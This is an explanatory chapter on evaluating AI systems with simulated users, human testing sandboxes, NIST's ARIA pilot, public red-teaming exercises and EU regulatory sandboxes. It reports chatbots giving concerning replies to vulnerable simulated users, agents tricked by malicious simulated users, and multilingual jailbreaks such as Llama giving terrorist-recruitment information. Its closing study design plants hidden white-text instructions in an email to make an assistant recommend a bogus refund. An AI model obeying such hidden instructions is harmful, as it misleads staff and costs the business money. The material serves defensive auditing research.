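Simulators also tended to give higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher by 18% of the scale and its human-likeness higher by 55%, though it rated task completion slightly lower. The benchmark's automatic check also often disagreed with people, who considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. This disagreement casts doubt on the exact success rates, but less on the comparison between people and simulators, because both did the same tasks.

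More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than the newer GPT-5 on an index from 0 to 100 that combined behaviour, ratings and success rates. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Telling a simulator how people behave did not help either. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, but its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

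The human results are an imperfect standard too. The participants lived in the United States and mostly spoke English as their first language. They were also acting, and a customer who has really lost £130 may argue for longer.

### Rankings that agree with people

SimulatorArena reports more favourable results. Dou and colleagues had 107 people work with nine AI assistants on a maths problem or a document, then rate the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the same users, and another model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

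GPT-4o was too wordy and polite when it had only basic information about the task, much as in the customer-service study. The researchers then gave it a profile of each real user, extracted from that person's conversation. A profile could cover what the user understood or wanted, and habits such as message length, grammar mistakes and willingness to push back.

The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. With profiles, the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. They calculated each correlation from 27 averages, one for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels or on each of three document types. Averaging was necessary because people often disagreed. Two people who used the same assistant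 on the same document topic gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time.

The correlation of 0.70 is based on only 27 points, which are not independent because each assistant supplies three of them. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4 to 0.85.

The profiles may also have given the simulator too much help, because they came from the conversations it was supposed to reproduce. A user who struggled with a poor assistant could be profiled as impatient, and that impatience could then lower the assistant's simulated rating. Auditors of an unreleased product have no such conversations, although they may be able to use some from an earlier version.

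### Why both results can hold

Simulated customers who are too easy to serve can inflate every assistant's score without changing the ranking. Suppose three assistants succeed with 50%, 60% and 70% of real customers, but with 64%, 74% and 84% of simulated ones. The rank correlation is 1, but every score is 14 points too high. A shop could still use the simulator to choose the best assistant, but if it required a success rate of 75%, it would wrongly approve the third, which succeeds with only 70% of real customers.

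The profiles probably matter too. An instruction to act like a real customer doesn't specify how often to be blunt or vague, so that is left to the model. A profile of a particular person is more specific, and a collection of profiles preserves some of the differences between people.

A simulator can give roughly the right success rates even if it doesn't sound like a person. In the customer-service study, GPT-4o scored 31.5 out of 100 for its communication style. Yet when the researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o and with people differed by 9.6 points on average, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. Auditors therefore can't tell whether a simulator's results are accurate or inaccurate from how natural it sounds.

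### Malicious and well-meaning users

Auditors can also simulate people they could not easily recruit. In *HAICOSYSTEM*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) created 132 scenarios in which an agent interacts with a simulated user and simulated tools. In one, smoke fills the kitchen of a smart home and the user tries to convince the agent that there is no fire. Some users are malicious, while others mean well but give vague instructions.

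In more than 8,000 simulations with 12 models, the agents showed safety risks in 62% of cases. This figure doesn't measure the failure rate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose scenarios in which safety was at stake, counted a case as risky if the judge flagged any of several kinds of risk, and tested models that are now far out of date.

The findings about conversation are likely to last longer. GPT-4-turbo showed up to three times as many risks when malicious users could send several messages instead of one, although this did not hold for the newest of the three collections of attacks. Well-meaning users sometimes prevented harm by supplying information that the agent lacked. A test could therefore miss a danger if its simulated users give more information than real users would.

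Reviewers found the simulated users believable in 92% of 100 sampled conversations, and the automated judge was 90% accurate when checked against domain experts. Neither check compared the simulated users with real ones. Believability is also a weak test, because each conversation can be believable even when the whole set is not, as when a thousand customers in a row are extremely polite.

Realism matters less when the simulated user is malicious. If its messages trick an agent into prescribing a controlled drug, a real attacker could send the same messages. The simulated tools are a bigger problem in these tests, because a real pharmacy's system might reject the prescription.

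### Simulated users in distress

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested how chatbots behave towards psychologically vulnerable users. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and mania, with six aims, such as getting confirmation of a false belief or permission for a risky plan. Each user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, or 810 conversations in all. The researchers ran the conversations with Petri, the auditing tool used in AuditBench, and a judge model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

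Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (about 1.0), followed by GPT-5 (3.0). Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis, so a test of single replies would have missed much of the problem.

The researchers also ran an experiment that would be unethical to run on patients. They went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a safer one, and continued both versions. The chatbot's replies in the safer version stayed less concerning for the next five turns, but only by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

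The simulator had instructions to provoke a failure, so some of the rise in scores may come from it pushing harder. The study can't establish a minimum risk for real users, although Weilnhammer and colleagues interpret their results as a "risk floor". Real users might push less than the simulator, or might talk to the chatbot every night for months.

To check the simulation, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. They said 44% read as genuine, another 36% were broadly plausible and only 1% were clearly artificial. Their ratings of the chatbots' behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the judge's, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge was therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but the clinicians didn't agree closely with each other. Nobody compared the simulated users with real patients or measured whether the replies would make anyone's condition worse. Microsoft,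 which employs one of the two corresponding authors, funded the clinicians' ratings, and its own Copilot was not among the nine chatbots.

A simulated patient may seem plausible but not match the traits the researchers specified. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians read simulated conversations and judged the user's risk of suicide. Their judgement matched the specified level in 71.6% of 208 ratings, and when it differed, they nearly always saw a lower risk. They agreed even less often with the specified level of openness about that risk (36.5%). A chatbot that seems too calm with a "high-risk" user may therefore be responding reasonably to what the simulator wrote.

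In *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients. The system's average authenticity rating was 4.60 out of 5. The researchers say this doesn't show that the psychological processes they modelled drive real patients' behaviour.

### What a good match would mean

These studies check simulators in very different ways, from how a message reads to whether tests with the simulator rank assistants correctly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring individual conversations, whole populations and rankings separately. The table also includes single messages, which Dou and colleagues tested by having a model guess which of two conversations involved a real person.

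| What auditors compare | A good match | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | A reader can't tell them from a real person's | The user may approve work that a real person would reject |
| One conversation | The user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner while reacting to a new agent | The users as a group may be too alike |
| A population | The mix of requests, complaints and approvals matches real use | Individual users may pursue the wrong goals |
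| The ranking of agents | Agents come out in the same order as with real users | Every agent's success rate may be too high |

One of their examples shows that a simulated user can write convincing messages and still misjudge an agent's work. The simulated user wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files, while another only wrote prompts for making the images elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect", a mistake that can be found only by checking what each agent delivered.

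To find out whether existing measures detect such problems, the researchers planted ten faults in a simulator and checked whether its scores fell. The faults included approving broken work, pursuing a different goal and favouring one agent. Measures adapted from SimulatorArena detected six of the ten, and those from the customer-service study detected none. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but they had designed them after seeing what the others missed, so somebody else should test them on different faults.

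Detecting a fault across many conversations is also easier than identifying the faulty ones. At a threshold that accepted 5% of conversations with certain planted faults, the researchers' best measure accepted only 10% of the sound simulated conversations. One fault made a simulator look better by cutting its conversations short. Simulated users normally talked for longer than real ones, so this brought the averages closer to real use.

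The researchers then tested six simulators on 351 sessions in which people had worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games. None was best at every level. SimulatorArena's method ranked the nine agents most accurately, putting 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order. The simulator that best matched the user population ordered only 26 pairs correctly. The same judge model interpreted the reactions of real and simulated users, so its errors could have made the rankings agree more than they should.

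### Questions for simulators and questions for people

Simulators can already show that a failure is possible. If a simulated customer talks the shop's assistant into an improper refund and the payment ledger confirms it, the weakness is real, even if the customer sounded unnatural. Simulators also suit retesting, because auditors can rerun the same simulated customers after each repair. A test that finds no failure is weaker evidence, since real customers may be more difficult.

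Simulation is a reasonable first step for comparing assistants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every area. Auditors should report whether the ranking stays the same when people replace the simulators.

The smaller set can also help correct a failure rate. Suppose the shop's assistant fails 22% of 1,000 simulated tasks. On 100 of those tasks, it fails 20% of the time with the simulator and 34% with people. Adding the 14-point difference to the overall rate gives an estimate of 36%. With only 100 tasks, the correction could easily be off by 10 points, but the uncorrected rate could be off by more without anyone knowing.

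Some questions are about how people themselves respond, so they have to be studied with real people from the start. A simulator can't establish how many bad refunds a tired employee approves, how much a novice learns from a model, whether a customer trusts the assistant enough to use it again, or whether a chatbot makes a distressed person worse. Researchers can't expose patients to harm to answer the last question, but they could compare simulated users with conversations that real users have agreed to share, and follow those users' health over time with clinicians involved.

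## Testing sandboxes for studying people and AI systems together

A testing sandbox is a controlled but realistic setting in which people use an AI system and researchers record what they do. For the online shop, it could be a copy of the refund screen with fictitious customers, a queue of requests and a log of every click. Researchers could then find out, without risking anyone's money, how many bad refunds a tired employee approves.

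The word "sandbox" has other meanings too. Programmers often use it for an isolated test machine that runs code. Such a machine can stop an agent from reaching the real mail server, but it doesn't need human users. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops or tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

People can easily mistake one kind of sandbox for another. Waseem, Hasan and colleagues built a platform in Finland where companies and universities can try AI services, with approval steps and a log of what everyone did. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (2026), they warn that these features do not make it a regulatory sandbox, which would also need a supervising authority and a formally agreed plan. It has not served as a testing sandbox either, because they tested whether the software blocked unauthorised actions but did not study how people used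 the AI.

### FRAME's plan for a shared sandbox

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, wants to build a testing sandbox that many organisations can share. Schwartz and Waters set out the plan in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (March 2026). They want to measure "user entropy", their term for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit a system into their work. A benchmark removes this variety by fixing the prompts.

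The sandbox would run each scenario on a commercial AI system in two ways, with human participants and with a program that conducts scripted chats. Large panels of remote participants would work through a realistic task, using the system however they liked. Software would log whether they used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations and whether they went back to their old way of working. Participants would also annotate their sessions, noting where they got confused or gave up.

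People and a language model would then score both sets of records using the same scoring guide. Comparing the four sets of scores could separate two problems. If human scorers find few faults in the scripted chats but many in the participants' sessions, the problem probably arises when people use the system. If the human scorers and the model disagree about the same session, the problem is in the scoring.

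FRAME would study dangerous subjects through harmless stand-ins. Researchers can't ethically make someone emotionally dependent on a chatbot, for example, but they could study a milder situation that involves the same mechanism. To protect companies' data, FRAME would recreate a workplace's tasks and constraints and recruit people who know the work, such as qualified nurses. It would not identify individual participants or score their performance. Schwartz and Waters accept that a stand-in can mislead if nobody has checked it against what it represents.

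A "metrics hub" would turn the records into six families of indicators. The examples below apply them to the shop.

| Family of indicators | What the shop might learn |
|---|---|
| Use and reach | Which staff use the assistant's recommendations, and how often |
| Tasks and interaction | How much time staff spend checking and correcting it |
| Access and performance | Whether it works equally well in different languages and with screen readers |
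| Risk and harm | When staff act on misleading recommendations |
| Value to the organisation | Whether refunds get faster and complaints fall |
| Wider and longer-term effects | Whether staff defer to it more as the months pass |

Most of this is still a plan. In March 2026, FRAME was still developing its infrastructure. Schwartz and Waters report no trials and leave the exact formulas and data formats for later. Virginia State University's *FRAME* page invites organisations to support evaluations but gives no results.

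Organisations would pay FRAME for trials or for access to detailed results. Sponsors could choose questions, but the university's policies would govern methods, analysis and publication, which would make it harder for a sponsor to suppress a bad result. But if sponsors choose the questions, FRAME may never study weaknesses that no sponsor wants to examine.

### What ARIA has tested

Schwartz and Waters had earlier helped the US standards agency NIST design a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which has run a pilot with people. Five organisations submitted seven applications, all of them chatbots, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025). The pilot had three scenarios, each with a harmless task in place of a more serious one.

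| Scenario | What the application should do | What the task stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Protecting private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences | Avoiding harms from personalisation, such as bias |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | Not stating falsehoods confidently |

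NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, it sent them fixed prompts. The meal planner got eight requests about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, a person with nut allergies and a person with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the application give information its rules forbade or withhold information its rules allowed. In field testing, people planned a meal or trip of their own, stopped when they had what they needed and filled in a questionnaire.

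Seven annotators then assessed 508 conversations. Their judgements show how much a violation rate can depend on the judging. The initial set published by NIST (2025) has 185 judgements that a rule was broken and 445 that none was, a violation rate of 29% excluding undecided cases. In a smaller set that NIST calls "calibrated", annotators found 49 violations in 267 judgements, or 18%. Calibration may explain only part of the difference, because the two sets may cover different conversations.

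In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) combined annotators' verdicts and testers' answers into risk scores for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest risk).

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing, scored by annotators | Field testing, scored by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| TV | 2.29 | 3.55 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
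| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Greenberg and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank the applications, because the method doesn't yet account for uncertainty. The meal planner scored far worse on the fixed prompts than with field testers. The researchers suggest that users may have missed faults, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real requests. Missed faults can't easily explain the whole gap, since the annotators also gave the field sessions a much lower risk score than the fixed prompts. But the model-testing score came from a small sample, so chance could account for some of the gap.

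The TV application shows a weakness of asking users to report faults. Field testers gave it the best possible score on whether it had revealed spoilers, but annotators gave the same kind of session a score of 3.26 for broken rules. Some of those violations may have involved withholding permitted information. Users may also have missed spoilers, because someone who hasn't seen a series can't always tell which details matter. FRAME will face the same problem if it relies on participants' reports. An employee who mistakenly approves a bad refund won't report it, so researchers need to know in advance which refunds are bad.

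The users' scores came from only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. NIST had originally planned field tests with several thousand people, split between test and control conditions. The pilot showed that NIST could collect and combine these kinds of evidence, but it was too small to estimate how often the applications fail in ordinary use. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme.

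The stand-ins also need testing. An application that reveals spoilers for a television series may still protect dangerous information quite well, because developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but few train them to withhold spoilers. To justify the substitution, NIST would need to show that applications that reveal more spoilers also reveal more dangerous information, and seven applications are too few to establish that.

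### Public red-teaming exercises

ARIA's red teamers came from a public exercise, one of three that Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues describe in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). Kennedy and colleagues argue that the members of a company's own red team may be too similar to one another, or too attached to the company's definitions of harm, to find everything that matters to users.

The ARIA exercise took place online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get the applications to produce harmful food advice, impossible travel plans and spoilers.

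The organisers then recruited from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise that October at CAMLIS, a security conference in Virginia. The red teamers attacked products from four companies and judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for the attacks. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 people took part over two days and found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. For example, Meta's Llama model gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The red teamers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

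The organisers never published the full report. A participant who helped write it says the same in *unofficial publication* (2025). The Decoder cites people who told *Wired* that officials withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. Without the report, other developers can't test their products against the 139 methods, and outsiders can't check how many of the methods are really different.

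In the third exercise, in late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator worked with partners in nine countries to look for cultural bias in several languages. Kennedy and colleagues give no failure rates, but they say the results helped build new tests.

The Llama result supports their case for a varied team, because a team that spoke only English probably wouldn't have found it. But none of the exercises compared a public team with a company's own team on the same product, so they don't show how much the public team added. They also give auditors little evidence about ordinary users, because the participants were trying to make the systems fail.

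### Regulatory sandboxes in the EU

According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes* page, the EU's AI Act allows companies to develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, in real-world conditions where appropriate. The work is largely legal. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur describes examining companies' legal questions so that their systems comply with the law before they reach the market. An exit report then records what the company did and learned.

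Few of these sandboxes exist. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites European Parliamentary Research Service figures showing that only Spain had one running in August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. The research service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that differences in national resources could lead companies to choose the least strict sandbox.

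Every member state was supposed to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, but a change to the law in July postponed the deadline by a year, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The same change lets the EU's AI Office set up an EU-wide sandbox, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

No EU sandbox appears to have published evidence on how people behave when they use the AI systems being tested. Under *Article 57* of the AI Act, an exit report can become public only if both the company and the authority agree. A company could therefore block publication of a report showing that users ignored every warning. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation* says that the draft rules call for public annual reports on sandbox activities, but an authority could write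 one without any data on users. Regulators who want such evidence could require it in the agreed plan, for instance by having a company count how often staff catch the system's mistakes.

### A study of the shop's refund warnings

The shop's auditors can run a useful experiment without a national programme. For example, they could test whether a warning helps staff catch refunds that an attacker has tricked the assistant into recommending.

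The auditors write an email from a customer who claims that a £130 parcel never arrived. In white text, they hide an instruction telling the assistant to recommend a refund and say the courier has confirmed the loss. The tracking record, one click away, shows that the parcel arrived. The instruction is harmless in the sandbox because the customer is fictitious and the approval button moves no money.

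The assistant might follow the instruction for some participants and ignore it for others, so the auditors record one successful attack and show every participant the same recommendation from that recording. They separately measure how often the attack succeeds.

A computer randomly assigns half the participants to the ordinary approval screen and half to the same screen with the message "This email contains hidden text. Check the tracking record before you approve." Before they start, the auditors choose their main measure, which is whether the participant approves the bad refund. The software also records whether the participant opened the tracking record.

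The auditors expect about 30% of people to approve the refund without the warning, and would consider the warning worthwhile if it cut this to 20%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, and they use the usual 5% significance level. The number of people they need in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80)]² ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² ≈ 293

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The first square root reflects the variation expected if the warning has no effect and both groups approve 25%, the average of the two rates. The second reflects the variation expected if the rates are 30% and 20%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller effects require far more people. To detect a fall from 30% to 25%, the auditors would need about 1,250 in each group.

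If a test with 293 people per group produced exactly the expected result, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about 3 to 17 percentage points. The auditors could then estimate the effect on the whole system. If the attack fools the assistant in 10% of attempts, the warning would cut the share of attempts that end in a payment from about 3% to 2%.

Few shops have 586 people handling refunds, but the auditors need fewer participants if each one handles several bad requests. Suppose each person works through 250 requests, five of them bad. One person's decisions tend to be alike, so the auditors have to make the same correction as for families of similar prompts. If the correlation is 0.2, they need 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many decisions, or about 527 per group. That takes 106 people per group, each deciding on five bad requests. At one request a minute, each person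 would work for just over four hours. Adding more bad requests would reduce the number of people further, but participants who kept seeing fraud would start to look for it.

The auditors should also count wrongly refused refunds among the 245 legitimate requests, and show the warning on some of those requests to measure how much it harms honest customers. A real detector would flag some forwarded newsletters and order confirmations, because they often contain hidden text.

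### Realism, consent and change over time

People may behave differently when they know they are in a study. They might read more carefully because someone is watching, or less carefully because no real money is involved. The auditors can reduce this problem by recruiting people with customer-service experience and copying the shop's queue, targets and interruptions. Before paying anyone, they can run the tasks with simulated users to catch faults such as a tracking record that doesn't load.

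If participants know about the hidden instruction, they will look for it, so the auditors can't explain everything in advance. The consent form can say that the study is about handling refunds with an AI assistant and that the auditors will withhold some details until the end. An ethics committee should decide whether withholding them is justified. Afterwards, the auditors should explain the deception, tell participants that such mistakes are common and let them withdraw their data.

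Employees need further protection because they may find it hard to refuse a study their employer supports, and may worry that a mistake will count against them. The auditors can keep individual results from the employer and report only group figures. Removing names may not be enough, because a person's job title and working hours can identify them in a small specialist team.

A four-hour session also can't show what happens when people see the same warning every day. The auditors could spread the work over four weeks and compare the groups each week. Suppose people with the warning approve 20% of bad refunds in the first week and 28% in the fourth, while the other group stays at 30%. The warning would have lost most of its effect. To measure the change reliably, the auditors would need enough decisions in each week, not just in total.

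The AI company may also update the model during those four weeks. Using a recorded recommendation keeps the study the same for everyone, but participants can't ask the assistant follow-up questions. After an update, the auditors can give the new model the same scripted requests. If its recommendations look similar, the findings about staff probably still apply, but if it now gives longer and more persuasive reasons for a refund, the auditors need to test people again.

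Finally, the auditors should compare participants' behavior in the sandbox with the shop's ordinary records. If participants open the tracking record for 60% of refunds but staff at work open it for only 10%, the study probably makes the approval process look safer than it is. If the two figures are similar, the auditors can be more confident in the result, although staff could still behave differently when they meet a real fraud.

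### Are these studies too slow or too artificial?

ARIA's public red teaming ended in October 2024, and NIST published its report on the pilot in November 2025. A company that releases a new model every few months can't wait a year for each result. NIST is also investing in faster tests. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme that tests models on unpublished data, and it intends to automate the programme fully. However, NIST still listed ARIA among its evaluation work in March 2026.

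Schwartz and Waters reply that a shared centre could work much faster than a team that starts from nothing. With permanent panels and ready-made scenarios, it could run tests on a regular schedule, like opinion polls. This is plausible, because the centre would not have to recruit new people for each test, but FRAME has not yet demonstrated it. With a panel already in place, the sessions in the shop's study would take only days, though designing the tasks and analysing the results would take longer. Paying the 212 participants £15 an hour would cost about £13,000.

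Some findings also remain useful after the model changes. If staff approve bad refunds because the screen shows a large green button beside a one-line summary, the screen will still need fixing after the model improves. Developers could run automated tests on every new version and save studies with people for changes to the screen, the staff's duties or the way the model presents its advice.

The objection that sandboxes are artificial is harder to answer. Participants approved 30% of bad refunds, but the shop can't assume that its own staff do the same. The comparison between the screens may be more reliable, since both groups worked under the same artificial conditions. But it could also mislead if people in a quiet study read a warning that busy staff would dismiss.

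A good result in the sandbox is therefore a reason to try the warning at work, but not enough to declare the approval process safe. The shop could give the warning to a random half of its refund teams and check a sample of approved refunds from every team against the tracking records. If the teams with the warning approve as many bad refunds as the others, the shop should trust that result over the sandbox result.
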